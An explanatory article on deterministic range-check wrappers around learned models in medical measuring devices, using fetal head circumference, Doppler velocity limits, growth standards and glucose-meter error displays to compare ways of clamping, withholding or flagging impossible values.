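# Deterministic safety wrappers for learned models in medical measurement devices

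## What a safety wrapper is and where it sits in a measuring device

Many medical devices produce a number, such as a blood pressure, an oxygen saturation or the length of a bone on an ultrasound image. Traditionally, an engineer wrote the formula that turned the signal into the number, or a clinician measured by hand on the screen. In a growing number of devices, a learned model does this step. A learned model is a statistical program, today usually a neural network, whose internal settings come from training on many examples. A safety wrapper is hand-written code around such a model. It checks every value the model returns against limits that the engineers fixed beforehand, and it alters or blocks any value that violates them before a person or program can use it.

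Sonographers measure fetal head circumference to date a pregnancy and to follow growth. At term it is roughly 340 mm. Suppose that the model in a device that has measured heads well for months returns 1,450 mm. A circle of that circumference is 46 cm across, nearly as wide as a newborn is long. The wrapper can reject the value by comparing it with a fixed number, which takes no knowledge of neural networks.

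Safety engineers have several names for this arrangement. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes "safety nets", meaning monitors and simple controllers around an unsafe machine-learning component. *RAISE* (2023), a safety scheme for AI in radiology, uses the term "output guardrails". Both terms are broader than "wrapper" because they also cover statistical detectors.

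### Measuring without calipers

To measure a head by hand, a sonographer finds the right cross-section, freezes the image and places calipers, which are movable markers on the screen. Products now on sale automate some or all of these steps.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared Clarius OB AI, software for a handheld scanner, in June 2024. According to the summary on file at the FDA (2024), a network outlines the fetal anatomy and places the calipers for head circumference and four other measurements. The user can adjust the calipers and remains responsible for confirming the result. The company has since added many more models to its app, which now contains 30, according to Imaging Technology News' *Clarius App Includes 30 Specialized Ultrasound AI Models* (2026). Of these, 12 automate steps in clinical measurements, from fetal biometry to bladder volume.

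Butterfly's Gestational Age Tool, which the FDA cleared on March 27, 2026, has no calipers. In the procedure on file at the FDA (2026), the user first measures the height of the uterus in centimetres to determine how many sweeps the tool needs. The user then moves the probe across the abdomen along paths shown in an animation, without relying on the live image, and a deep-learning model estimates the gestational age from the recorded sweeps. Butterfly Network (2026) calls the tool "fully automated", and the company said in Reuters' *AI ultrasound pregnancy tool gets US approval* (2026) that users need not capture or interpret images or measure the fetus. The clearance covers the age only as additional information, not as a basis for managing the pregnancy or planning the delivery.

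In February 2026, the FDA created a new class of device for Delivery Date AI, which predicts the day of birth. Its maker, Ultrasound AI (2026), states that the prediction uses only standard ultrasound images.

None of the three regulatory documents describes a limit on the output. Clarius's summary mentions a risk analysis, "appropriate risk controls" and post-processing algorithms, without details. Butterfly's mentions software verification and validation. The FDA (2026) order for Delivery Date AI requires makers of such software to supply a hazard analysis and a technical description with inputs, outputs and limitations, but it does not require a range check. Public documents of this kind leave out most of the engineering, so any of these devices may well contain a wrapper, and an outsider cannot tell. *RAISE* says that output guardrails in radiology AI are "only seldom in place", but it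 dates from 2023, before the FDA authorised any of these products.

### The path of one measurement

To produce the head measurement of 1,450 mm, the probe first sends pulses of sound into the abdomen and records the echoes, which the device assembles into an image. The image comes with a few facts about how the device made it, most importantly the scale, which is the number of millimetres per pixel.

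The next step is an input check. It may simply confirm that the scale is present and that the user has chosen the obstetric setting, and it may also include a second statistical program that looks for images unlike those in the training set. The check is needed because a model produces a result even when the input is unsuitable. *MLGuard* (2023) illustrates this with recordings of brain activity, which can have the right type and dimensions and still be wrong for the model.

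Then the model runs. *Segmentation-Based vs. Regression-Based Biomarker Estimation* (Zhang, Petitjean and Ainouz, 2022) compares two ways to measure head circumference from an image. In the standard method, a network marks the pixels of the skull (segmentation), and further code fits an ellipse to them and computes its perimeter. In the other, a network estimates the circumference directly from the image (regression). With either method, the resulting number is the raw output, here 1,450 mm.

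The wrapper checks the model's raw output against the limits and produces the released value, the only result that the screen, the patient's record or another program should receive. The released value may be the raw output unchanged, a permitted value in its place, or a message that the measurement failed. The device also logs the raw output, the limits and the action taken. If it logged only released values, the manufacturer would see that a measurement had failed but not that the model had output a head width of 46 cm. Under the scheme in *RAISE*, a detected problem should also trigger an alert to the manufacturer while the platform withholds the result from clinical users.

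Other calculations often use the head circumference. In Clarius's testing, a standard set of formulas, the Hadlock equations, converted fetal measurements into gestational ages. If the check sits in the code that draws the screen, the display can stay blank while the rejected value of 1,450 mm still enters the age formula. The wrapper therefore belongs directly after the model, before any other code uses the output. Where users can move the calipers themselves, the corrected value needs the same check, because users also make mistakes. A hospital can also add a second layer outside the device, on the platform that collects results from many manufacturers' models, and *RAISE* suggests that this may be necessary.

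Putting the check in separate code makes that code safety-critical. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) draws on interviews with engineers of safety-critical systems, one of whom objected that "the safety is now moved from the model to the monitor". The monitor's designers then have to show that the model cannot interfere with it, for example by crashing the program that both share. Another interviewee worried about computing power, because a car has little to spare for monitoring. That worry hardly applies to a range check, which needs only two comparisons.

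### Why a good model can return an impossible number

A regression network usually ends in a weighted sum:

f(x) = w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + … + wₙhₙ(x) + b

Here x is the image, each h is a feature that the earlier layers compute from it, and the weights w and the constant b come from training. The sum can be any real number. If the weighted features add up to −400 and b is 350, the model outputs a head circumference of −50 mm. Only the engineers' documentation, not the arithmetic, specifies that the result is a length in millimetres.

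Training brings the sum close to the right answers on the training images, so similar images also get sensible values. An image from an unfamiliar scanner, or one that shows the mother's bladder instead of the head, can give the features values that no training image produced, and then nothing keeps the sum near 340. *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (Qin, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites a possible 25% drop in overlap score when a heart segmentation model trained on one vendor's scanners is used on other manufacturers' point-of-care devices.

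The ellipse method rules out negative lengths but not huge ones. The marked region can extend past the skull, an ellipse fitted to a short arc can be several times too big, and a wrong scale makes every length wrong by the same factor.

A model with good average accuracy can still return an impossible value. Suppose a model is off by 2 mm on each of 999 heads and returns 1,450 mm for the thousandth, whose true value is 340 mm. The mean absolute error is (999 × 2 + 1,110) / 1,000, or about 3.1 mm, which still looks respectable. The root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight, is about 35 mm and would expose the fault, but only if the test set contained the bad case. If a model produced an impossible value for one patient in a hundred, a study of 111 patients would include no such case about one time in three. Butterfly's clinical study had 111 patients, which is too few to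 rule out such a fault, though nothing in its summary points to one.

The same summary gives an example of a small average error alongside large individual errors. With one of the two probes, the tool's estimates of gestational age at 28 to 37 weeks differed by half a day on average from the age based on last menstrual period. The limits of agreement, which should contain about 95% of the differences, ran from 18 days below that age to 19 days above it. Sonographers' measurements had nearly the same spread, so much of it probably comes from the reported dates rather than the model. Ultrasound AI's headline R² of 0.92, from a study of more than 5,700 patients, also describes the group and doesn't show how large the worst individual error was.

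Qin and colleagues report both measurement error and outright failures for their model, SonoBase, which outlines a structure after the user clicks on it or draws a box around it. Its head-circumference error is 1.81 mm, less than the disagreement between human observers. On test images of many organs, a comparison model failed in one case in four; SonoBase produced a usable outline in 81% of those cases and failed in the rest. Overlap scores, the usual measure for segmentation, can also mislead. *Measurement-Oriented Evaluation of Deep Learning Models for Automated Fetal Head Biometry* points out that a small deviation along a critical part of the skull outline barely changes the score but can still produce a meaningful error in the circumference.

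### The wrapper in symbols

Let x be the input, that is, the image together with its scale and the device settings. The model f returns the raw output y = f(x). The allowed set C(x) contains all the values that may pass for this input. The wrapper W takes y and x and gives the released value:

W(y, x) = y, if y lies in C(x)

W(y, x) = a value from C(x), or "no number", if it does not

If the allowed set were 0 to 500 mm, an illustrative range, the wrapper would pass a raw output of 338 mm unchanged but not one of 1,450 mm. The allowed set is written C(x) because some limits depend on the input x. For example, a scan that shows only the first 10 cm below the skin cannot contain as large a head as one that shows 20 cm. When the limits are the same for every input, the set can be written as C.

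The wrapper releases either a value in C(x) or no value, whatever f returns. That property alone is easy to guarantee. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes the extreme case of a monitor so strict that every input triggers a warning, which makes the system safe but its performance bad. A useful wrapper must also release nearly all correct values, and whether it does depends on C.

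### Penalties and confidence scores

Developers have two other ways to deal with impossible values, and it is easy to take either for a wrapper.

One is a penalty during training. Training adjusts the weights to make a quantity called the loss small, and a developer can add a term for outputs beyond a limit u:

loss = mean of (f(x) − true value)² + λ · mean of (max(0, f(x) − u))²

The number λ sets how much the second term, the penalty, counts. The penalty makes a value like 1,450 mm less likely, but it applies only to the images in the training set. A model that already fits those images well rarely exceeds the limit on them, so the penalty is close to zero and changes little. Once the weights are final, the device no longer computes the loss, so the weighted sum can still exceed the limit on an image unlike those in the training set.

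The other is a confidence score. *Confident Head Circumference Measurement from Ultrasound with Real-time Feedback for Sonographers* (2019) applies one to this measurement. A probabilistic network produces several outlines of the same head, the spread among the resulting circumferences gives an upper and a lower bound, and a "variance score" summarises how much the outlines differ. A device could use the score to reject images from poor viewing angles. But every outline comes from the same network, so the outlines can be similar and still wrong. The paper leaves heads with abnormal anatomy to future work, although it describes them as clinically the most important cases to identify. Engineers in the interview study also complained that the relationship between a confidence measure and correct behaviour is unclear, which makes it hard to write a monitoring rule around the measure.

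*Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) makes the same distinction between monitoring by a set of rules, as in conventional software, and monitoring by a model's own prediction probabilities. A device can use both. The rule "show nothing if the variance score exceeds 5" is fixed code, but it does not limit the circumference. If all the samples are near 1,450 mm, the score is low and the device displays the value.

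### What "deterministic" means

A wrapper is deterministic, which means that the same raw output with the same settings always leads to the same action. If the upper limit is 500 mm, it always stops an output of 1,450 mm. A network whose weights no longer change is usually repeatable too; Clarius's summary describes its algorithms as "non-adaptive". The practical difference is that an engineer can read the wrapper's two comparisons and work out what they will do with any number, which nobody can do by reading the millions of weights in a network.

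A deterministic wrapper can still be wrong. If the true circumference is 340 mm and the model returns 290 mm, the wrapper passes the error every time. If someone enters the upper limit in centimetres, as 50 instead of 500, the wrapper blocks every healthy head at term. Errors can also come from "not a number", a value in computer arithmetic that results from operations such as zero divided by zero. Any test of whether it is larger or smaller than another value is false, so code that blocks values below the lower limit or above the upper one lets it through. Writing the code to pass only values that are at least the lower limit and at most the upper one prevents this.

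A limit can also reintroduce statistical error if it depends on a learned model's output. For example, the largest permitted head circumference might depend on the week of pregnancy, which a second network estimates. The comparison is still fixed code, but an error in the estimated week changes the limit. If the error is large enough, the wrapper will block a correct measurement or pass one that is far too big for the fetus.

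## Where the limits come from

Engineers can be far surer of some limits than of others. Physical limits are the firmest, since they follow from geometry, physics or the definition of the quantity and hold for every patient. Instrument limits bound what the device can measure at its current settings. They are just as exact, but they change whenever the user changes a setting. Physiological limits come from what researchers have observed in patients, and a rare patient can exceed them.

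Some physical limits need no derivation. A length cannot be negative, and an oxygen saturation is a percentage, so it cannot exceed 100. Others, such as an upper limit for head circumference, require a little geometry.

### The perimeter bound

If an ultrasound image shows tissue to a depth of 160 mm and across a width of 140 mm, its border is 2 × (160 + 140) = 600 mm long, and no convex outline inside it can be longer. (A convex shape, such as an ellipse, has no dents.) This is because the rectangle can be trimmed down towards the outline with straight cuts that touch the outline without crossing it. Each cut shortens the border by replacing a bent stretch with a straight line between the same two points. Enough cuts bring the remaining shape as close to the outline as anyone likes, so the outline cannot be longer than 600 mm.

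A wrapper can compute this cap for each image without any data about fetuses. If the software always fits an ellipse, the cap can be tighter, because an ellipse leaves the corners of the rectangle empty. The ellipse with the largest perimeter that fits in this view touches all four sides and has a perimeter of about 472 mm. There is no such cap for an outline that isn't convex. A network that marks skull pixels individually can leave a ragged edge, and code that follows every notch of that edge can return more than 600 mm for a head that lies entirely inside the image.

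The cap is also valid only if the whole head is in view. If the sonographer zooms in until the image covers only 90 by 80 mm, the cap falls to 340 mm. A head with a circumference of 350 mm, which is ordinary at 40 weeks, then extends beyond the image. Software can still fit an ellipse to the visible parts of the skull and get the correct 350 mm, but the wrapper would reject it. The wrapper can check that the whole ellipse lies inside the image, but only if the model supplies an outline, which a regression network does not.

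A wrong pixel scale does more harm. In an 800 by 700 pixel image with a true scale of 0.2 mm per pixel, a head 340 mm around measures 1,700 pixels, and the cap is 3,000 pixels. If the file gives the scale as 0.4 mm, the head comes out at 680 mm, but the cap rises to 1,200 mm and the wrapper passes the value. Because the error multiplies both the measurement and the cap, the check cannot detect it unless the wrapper gets the size of the view from another source, such as the scanner's depth setting. The cap then stays at 600 mm and the wrapper stops the 680 mm value. With a recorded scale of 0.3 mm, the head would come out at 510 mm, and only the ellipse cap of 472 mm would stop it.

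Geometry can also supply a lower limit, though a weaker one. *International standards for fetal growth based on serial ultrasound measurements* (Papageorghiou, Ohuma and colleagues, 2014) required the head to fill at least 30% of the monitor. If that means 30% of the image area, the head in the 160 by 140 mm view covers at least 6,720 mm². A circle has the shortest border of any shape with that area, 291 mm. If a reading is smaller, either it is wrong or the sonographer left the view too deep for a small head. The second explanation is common enough that a wrapper should not treat this limit as physical.

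### The fastest flow that pulsed Doppler can measure

Doppler ultrasound works out the speed of blood from the change in frequency between the sound sent and the echo received. If the scanner transmits at frequency f0 and the blood moves at speed v, at an angle θ to the beam, the change is

Δf = 2·f0·v·cos θ / c

where c is the speed of sound, which scanners take to be 1,540 m/s in soft tissue. The factor 2 is there because the moving blood shifts the frequency once when it receives the sound and again when it sends it back. The cosine picks out the part of the motion that runs along the beam.

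In pulsed Doppler, the scanner sends a short pulse, waits, and listens only for the echo from a chosen depth. Each pulse gives one sample of the frequency change. The number of pulses per second is the pulse repetition frequency, or PRF. A wave needs at least two samples per cycle, or it becomes indistinguishable from a slower wave through the same sample points. (For the same reason, wagon wheels in films can seem to turn backwards.) The largest change that the scanner can measure correctly is therefore PRF/2, which engineers call the Nyquist limit. Putting Δf = PRF/2 into the Doppler equation and solving for v gives

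v_max = c·PRF / (4·f0·cos θ)

The scanner cannot simply raise the PRF, because each pulse has to reach the depth D and return before the next one leaves. The round trip takes 2D/c seconds, so

PRF ≤ c / (2D)

Smith (2016), in a lecture handout on ultrasound physics, combines the two into v_max = c²/(8·f0·D·cos θ).

For a vessel 15 cm deep, the round trip is 30 cm and takes 195 microseconds, which allows at most 5,133 pulses per second. With f0 = 2.5 MHz and the beam pointing straight along the flow (θ = 0), the limit is

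v_max = 1,540 × 5,133 / (4 × 2,500,000) ≈ 0.79 m/s

According to course notes from SOCR at the University of Michigan, the maximum measurable speed multiplied by the depth is constant for a given frequency, so at half the depth the scanner can measure twice the speed, 1.58 m/s. Lowering the frequency also raises the maximum speed, which is 0.99 m/s at 2 MHz and 15 cm. Radiopaedia's *Nyquist limit* gives a maximum of 1 m/s at a depth of 6 cm, which matches the formula for a frequency of about 5 MHz.

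Blood that moves faster than the limit produces a wrong reading. The scanner shows the true speed minus a whole multiple of twice the limit, according to *StaBle*, a 2025 paper on extending the range of Doppler imaging. With a limit of 0.79 m/s, blood moving at 1.00 m/s appears as 1.00 − 1.58 = −0.58 m/s, which is slower flow in the opposite direction. Engineers call this aliasing. A range check never catches an aliased reading, because every aliased reading lies within the limits. It does catch a learned model that returns 1.4 m/s from a Doppler trace that runs only from −0.79 to +0.79 m/s, since that number cannot have come from the trace.

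Users can also move the range. If all the blood flows one way, they can shift the baseline to give the unused negative half of the scale to the positive side, so that the scale runs from 0 to 1.58 m/s. 123sonography's *Pulsed Wave Doppler (PW-Doppler)* describes this as a way to "stretch" the Nyquist limit, although the total width stays at 1.58 m/s. Any backward flow now aliases, so −0.30 m/s appears as +1.28 m/s. A wrapper that still used −0.79 to +0.79 m/s would reject correct readings of 1.2 m/s, so it has to read the baseline setting as well as the PRF.

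The wrapper should also read the actual PRF rather than calculate it from the depth. Some scanners have a mode that deliberately breaks the inequality PRF ≤ c/(2D) by sending the next pulse before the last echo has returned. According to *Basics of Functional Echocardiography in Children and Neonates*, the scanner then picks up flow from more than one place. *StaBle* describes another method, which sends pulses at two or more rates. Only aliased speeds change with the rate, so software can compare the readings and recover the true speed. In both modes, correct values can lie beyond the limit calculated from the depth alone.

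Continuous-wave Doppler has no upper velocity limit, according to *Introduction to neonatologist-performed echocardiography*. One crystal transmits all the time while a second one receives, so there are no pulses and no PRF. However, the scanner cannot determine the depth an echo came from, and the reading covers everything along the beam. Cardiologists use this mode for the fast jets through narrowed heart valves, which can exceed 4 m/s. A wrapper that applied the pulsed limit of 0.79 m/s there would reject nearly all the important measurements.

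The arithmetic behind an instrument limit is as reliable as that behind the perimeter bound, but the limit is correct only if the wrapper has the right mode, PRF, frequency, baseline and angle. An error in the angle, like one in the pixel scale, changes the measurement and its limit by the same factor, so comparing them doesn't reveal it. If the user enters 60° when the true angle is 50°, both the speed and the limit come out 29% too high.

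### Limits from a growth standard

Neither kind of limit helps much with a head circumference of 420 mm at 20 weeks. A head that size would fit in the image, but no healthy fetus of that age has one nearly that large, so the wrapper needs data on fetuses to catch the value.

Papageorghiou and colleagues collected such data in eight countries for the INTERGROWTH-21st project. They followed healthy, well-nourished women from early pregnancy, scanned them about every five weeks and used the 4,321 pregnancies that ended in the live birth of a single baby without malformations. From the measurements they derived equations for the average and the standard deviation at each gestational age. With w as the age in weeks, the average head circumference in millimetres is

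mean = −28.2849 + 1.69267·w² − 0.397485·w²·ln w

At 33 weeks, this equation gives an average of 301.5 mm, and the matching equation for the standard deviation (SD) gives 9.8 mm. A wrapper can set its limits a fixed number of SDs on either side of the average. INTERGROWTH-21st's *International Fetal Growth Standards* (2023) tabulates values up to 3 SD, and the equations give limits beyond that.

| Gestational age | Average (mm) | ±3 SD (mm) | ±5 SD (mm) |
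|---|---|---|---|
| 20 weeks | 172.5 | 150.2–194.8 | 135.3–209.7 |
| 28 weeks | 260.4 | 233.5–287.2 | 215.7–305.0 |
| 33 weeks | 301.5 | 272.0–331.1 | 252.3–350.7 |
| 40 weeks | 333.9 | 295.2–372.7 | 269.3–398.6 |

If head sizes in healthy fetuses follow a normal distribution, a wrapper with limits at ±3 SD from the average would reject the correct measurement for about 27 fetuses in 10,000. With limits at ±5 SD, it would reject fewer than one in a million.

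The first of these figures is probably too low, and the second is largely an extrapolation. Papageorghiou and colleagues found no evidence against a normal distribution, but a few thousand pregnancies cannot show what happens once in a million. Their fitted curves are also narrower than the data, by an average of 2 to 3 mm at the 3rd and 97th centiles. If that gap carried over in full to the tails, limits at ±3 SD would refuse measurements from about 80 in 10,000 healthy fetuses. Part of the gap exists because the observed centiles pool all scans from a week, during which the head grows, so the true number is probably between the first figure and 80 in 10,000.

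The researchers also removed 14 of roughly 61,000 head measurements before fitting the curves because they looked implausible or lay more than 5 SD from the average. Trained sonographers had taken the measurements on healthy fetuses, and in a normal distribution one would expect none of them to lie beyond 5 SD. Most of the 14 were presumably mistakes, which supports the wide limit, because in healthy pregnancies a value that far from the average is much more likely to be an error than a true measurement.

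The limits apply only to measurements made the way INTERGROWTH-21st sonographers made them, by fitting an ellipse to the outer edge of the skull. In *Small size, big problems*, Haddad, Hadi and colleagues (2024) mention another method in use, which adds the width and length of the head and multiplies the sum by 1.62. For the same two diameters, this gives a result almost 3% larger than the ellipse does. At 33 weeks the difference is about 8 mm, which is most of a standard deviation.

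The limits also depend on the population. *Neonatal head circumference by gestation reflects adaptation to maternal body size* compares nearly 424,000 Lithuanian newborns with the INTERGROWTH-21st standard for newborns. The lowest centiles match, but at term the Lithuanian middle and upper centiles are a full centile channel higher. As an illustration, if heads in a population averaged one SD larger than the standard, the upper limit at +3 SD would be only 2 SD above that population's average, and that limit alone would reject the measurements of about 230 in 10,000 healthy babies.

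### Tight limits and unusual patients

Tighter limits catch smaller errors. If a head at 33 weeks is average in size, an output 40 mm too high falls outside the ±3 SD limit but within the ±5 SD limit. Tighter limits also cause more false rejections, in which the wrapper rejects a correct value because the patient is unusual.

The less often a model fails, the larger the share of refusals that fall on correct measurements. Suppose a model makes a gross error, large enough to fall outside limits at either ±3 SD or ±5 SD, once in 1,000 scans. In 10,000 scans of healthy fetuses, the ±3 SD limits would stop the 10 errors and about 27 correct values, so nearly three refusals in four would be mistakes. The ±5 SD limits would stop the same 10 errors and almost no correct values.

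That calculation covers only healthy fetuses, but obstetricians measure heads largely to find fetuses that are not healthy. Haddad and colleagues define microcephaly before birth as a head circumference more than 3 SD below the average for the gestational age. ISUOG (2016), the international society for ultrasound in obstetrics, recommends referral to a specialist centre at 2 SD below the average in its guidance on Zika virus, which can damage the fetal brain. It also recommends that doctors discuss testing the amniotic fluid and consider an MRI scan if the head circumference falls below −3 SD on later scans. A wrapper with a lower limit at −3 SD would withhold the measurement for every fetus that meets Haddad and colleagues' definition, so doctors would not see the result that should prompt them to consider these tests.

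Large heads raise the same problem, and for them even ±5 SD is too tight. In hydrocephalus, fluid collects in the brain and can stretch the skull. *A Needle in the Fetal Brain* (Swetha, Dhananjaya and colleagues, 2021) reports a fetus at 37 weeks whose head was 122 mm wide. The INTERGROWTH-21st equations give an average of 92.6 mm and an SD of 3.6 mm for that age, so the head was about 8 SD above average. The width fell to 92 mm after doctors drained about 350 ml of fluid through a needle, which shows that the measurement was real. In *Abstracts from Hydrocephalus 2022* (2022), Jabbar describes a baby born at 38 weeks with a head circumference of 460 mm, after a scan at 35 weeks had shown an enlarged head. That is more than 11 SD above the fetal average, yet it would pass both the perimeter bound of 600 mm and the ellipse cap of 472 mm.

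The measurement matters most for these patients. *Fetal cerebral ventriculomegaly*, a review of enlarged fluid spaces in the fetal brain, suggests that a planned caesarean may be the best option if the head is likely to be too big for the mother's pelvis. An obstetrician cannot judge that without a measurement, but a sonographer can take one by hand if the device makes clear that it has rejected a value.

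Hospitals that specialise in such conditions would see far more refusals than would be expected from the normal curve. *Abnormal Head Size in Children and Adolescents with Congenital Nervous System Disorders* covers 327 patients whose head sizes ranged from 7.4 SD below the average to 8.3 SD above it. Their spread was 2.14 times that of healthy children. If their sizes were roughly normally distributed around their own average, limits at ±3 SD would refuse about 17% of them and limits at ±5 SD about 2%. These patients were children, not fetuses, but a fetal medicine clinic also sees a selected group.

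Still, a normal patient can produce an extreme reading. *A Case of Ultrasound Suspected Microcephaly With a Normal Head Circumference* describes a fetus whose head measured 5.1 SD below average before birth but turned out to be normal, even though several specialists had checked the scans. Haddad and colleagues put the false-positive rate at about 40% even for readings 3 SD or more below average. The case also shows that the SD score depends on the growth chart. At 40 weeks and 2 days, the head measured 301.5 mm, which is −4.0 SD in the case report but between −2 and −3 SD in the INTERGROWTH-21st table. A wrapper with limits at ±3 SD would have refused the measurement using the report's score but passed it using INTERGROWTH-21st.

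A device can use all three kinds of limit together and allow only values that satisfy every one. For a fetus of 33 weeks in the 160 by 140 mm view, the ellipse cap allows up to 472 mm and the growth standard at ±5 SD allows 252 to 351 mm. The growth standard, which is the least certain limit, therefore sets both ends of the combined range. To keep the certainty of the perimeter bound, an engineer has to store the limits separately so that the device can distinguish an impossible value from a rare one.

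### When the gestational age is wrong

An average fetus at 22 weeks has a head circumference of 196.3 mm. If its age is recorded as 20 weeks, the upper limit at +3 SD is 194.8 mm and the wrapper rejects a correct measurement. The wrapper also rejects an average 20-week head recorded as 22 weeks, because it measures 172.5 mm and the lower limit is 172.6 mm. Later in pregnancy, heads grow more slowly and vary more in size, so a two-week error matters less. An average head at 38 weeks is less than 1 SD above the average for 36 weeks.

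A wrong age can also let errors through. Suppose the fetus is at 22 weeks, the record says 20, and the model returns 160 mm, which is 36 mm too small. That is 4.6 SD below the average for 22 weeks but only 1.7 SD below the average for the recorded 20 weeks, so the wrapper passes it.

The worst arrangement is to estimate the age from the measurement that the wrapper is meant to check. Suppose a fetus at 33 weeks has a head circumference of 301.5 mm, but the model returns 230 mm. A formula that converts head circumference to age will give 25 weeks, and 230 mm is exactly average at 25 weeks, so the wrapper will accept the error. It will accept any other value within the range of the chart in the same way, because the limits are set around whatever the model returns. ISUOG advises against dating a pregnancy by head circumference, especially in the last three months, for a related clinical reason.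 A small head would make the fetus look younger instead of smaller.

The age should therefore come from a source other than the current scan. According to ISUOG, the most accurate source is the fetus's crown-to-rump length, measured before 14 weeks. If the age is uncertain by a week either way, the wrapper can take its lower limit from the week before and its upper limit from the week after. At 33 weeks, this widens the ±3 SD range from 272–331 mm to 266–338 mm. For a woman whose first scan is late in pregnancy and who has no reliable dates, the wrapper can use a range covering every age from 14 to 40 weeks. At ±5 SD, that range is about 70 to 399 mm, which would reject a measurement of 1,450 mm but catch few subtler errors.

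## What the device does when a value breaks a limit

When a wrapper finds a raw output outside the limits, the device can clamp the value, which means replacing it with the nearest limit. It can also withhold the value and tell the clinician that the measurement failed, substitute a value from a simpler method that doesn't use a learned model, or show the raw output with a warning.

Suppose that a model returns 1,450 mm for a fetus at 33 weeks, and that the wrapper uses the growth standard's limits at ±5 SD, which are 252 and 351 mm. The four actions then lead to different results:

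| Action | Clinician sees | Record contains | Connected device receives | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp | 351 mm | 351 mm | 351 mm | The failure passes for a large head |
| Withhold | "Measurement failed" | The reason, without a value | A failure code, without a value | Nobody measures the head, or somebody does so too late |
| Substitute | A value from the simpler method | The value and the name of the method | The value, ideally with the method | The methods disagree, or both fail |
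| Warn | 1,450 mm and a warning | The value and the warning | 1,450 mm, perhaps without the warning | A person or program uses the value anyway |

### How clamping hides a failure

A clinician who sees 351 mm on the screen has no reason to suspect a software fault. At 33 weeks, that is 5 SD above the average fetal head size, which could mean hydrocephalus. Similarly, a raw output of −50 mm would become 252 mm and look like severe microcephaly.

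Repeating the scan may make things worse. If the model returns 900 mm the second time and 2,000 mm the third, the screen shows 351 mm every time, and the clinician will reasonably take three identical readings as confirmation. Other programs can't detect the problem either. A formula that converts head circumference to age would put this fetus beyond 40 weeks, because the average head at 40 weeks measures 334 mm.

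Clamping can make an error smaller but more harmful. One argument for it is that it never moves the output further from the true value when that value is within the limits. If the true circumference is 301 mm and the model outputs 1,450 mm, clamping to 351 mm cuts the error from 1,149 mm to 50 mm. But a clinician would have ignored a reading of 1,450 mm and might order tests because of one of 351 mm.

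Clamping makes more sense when the output is just outside a physical limit. If a model returns an oxygen saturation of 100.4%, showing 100% changes the reading very little. An engineer could clamp values up to 100.5% and withhold anything higher, since a model that returns 130% has probably failed.

### Why a glucose meter shows "HI"

Withholding keeps a false number off the screen, but it can also throw away useful information. Home glucose meters avoid this by showing "HI" when the reading is above the range they can report and "LO" when it is below. "HI" on a meter with an upper limit of 600 mg/dL tells the user that their glucose is above 600, which is an emergency. (Before a meal, a healthy person's level is usually below 100.)

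LifeScan's SureStep meter was supposed to show "HI" at 500 mg/dL and above. Meters made before August 1997 could show "Er 1" instead, which looks like a fault in the meter or the test. By the time LifeScan recalled them in 1998, the FDA had received reports of two deaths (FDA 1998). Both people had very high glucose, repeatedly got the error message and delayed seeking medical care. The FDA still told owners to keep using the meter, because not testing would be far more dangerous.

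A similar problem led to another recall in February 2026. Trividia Health's TRUE METRIX meters show the code "E-5" both for glucose above 600 mg/dL and for a test strip error. According to the FDA's *Risks of Using TRUE METRIX Blood Glucose Monitoring Systems by Trividia Health* (2026), someone with very high glucose may blame the strip and delay treatment, while someone with low glucose may treat themselves for high glucose and lower it further. By January 16, 2026, the company had reported 114 serious injuries and one death associated with the issue, though the FDA doesn't say how many of these the code caused. Trividia first rewrote the instructions. In May, it announced that new meter software would be the most effective long-term solution (Trividia Health, 2026).

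The device should store an out-of-range reading as carefully as it displays one. Suppose a patient's three readings are 300, "HI" (above 600) and 280 mg/dL. If the software leaves out the "HI", the average is 290. If it stores "HI" as 600, the average is 393, which is too low by an unknown amount. Storing "above 600" lets a later program report the average as "at least 393". Formats for exchanging medical data can carry this information. FHIR, a widely used one, has a field for "greater than" and another for the reason a value is missing. If a device instead sends 0 or 999 to mean "no number", any program that doesn't recognise the code will treat it as a measurement.

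"HI" would often be the wrong message for a learned model. In a glucose meter, more glucose produces a stronger signal from the strip, so a reading above the range normally means that the glucose is high. A network that returns 1,450 mm for a fetal head may have measured the mother's bladder instead, so the number is not evidence that the head is large. Unless tests show that outputs above the limit come from patients with high true values, the device should report that the measurement failed.

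### Falling back on a simpler method

For head circumference, the simpler method could be older image-processing code that finds the bright edge of the skull and fits an ellipse to it. The device could also prompt the sonographer to place calipers by hand. SureStep owners could fall back on the test strip, which changed colour with glucose. The FDA told anyone who saw "Er 1" to compare the dot on the strip with the chart on the bottle. A dot at least as dark as the chart meant very high glucose. This comparison gave no exact number but didn't depend on the meter's software.

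A substitute value can mislead if it comes from a method with a different bias. At 33 weeks, the formula based on the head's two diameters gives about 8 mm more than fitting an ellipse does, which is roughly what a head grows in a week at that stage. If the device fitted an ellipse at one visit and used the diameters at the next, the fetus would seem to have grown for an extra week. The device should therefore show and store the method's name with the value.

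Both methods can also fail for the same reason. A wrong pixel scale makes both results wrong by the same factor, and a blurred skull is hard for any program to outline. The fallback runs only on scans the model has failed on, so its accuracy on ordinary scans is a poor guide to how well it will work. Developers need to test it on rejected scans, and the device has to apply the same range check to its output as to the model's.

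### Warnings and the people who see them

A warning is the best choice when the value may well be correct, as it was for the baby with hydrocephalus whose head measured 460 mm. There is no reason to show a value that no patient can have, such as 1,450 mm. A device can therefore withhold values beyond the physical and instrument limits and show values beyond the physiological limits with a warning. The wrapper then guarantees only that any value shown is within the physical and instrument limits.

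Warnings also lose their effect if users stop paying attention. Some evidence comes from bedside monitors, which sound an alarm when a vital sign leaves a set range. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours, during which 5,070 alarms went off. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, only 13% in intensive care and 1% on the general ward needed any action. Many of the alarms that needed no action were still correct. On the ward, 87% of the 266 heart-rate alarms reflected the patient's actual state, yet none needed a response.

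The researchers counted how many alarms without a need for action each patient had set off in the previous two hours. They then timed how long the nurse took to enter or look into the room after a new, potentially critical alarm. Their statistical model gave these response times:

| Alarms in the previous two hours that needed no action | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
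| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

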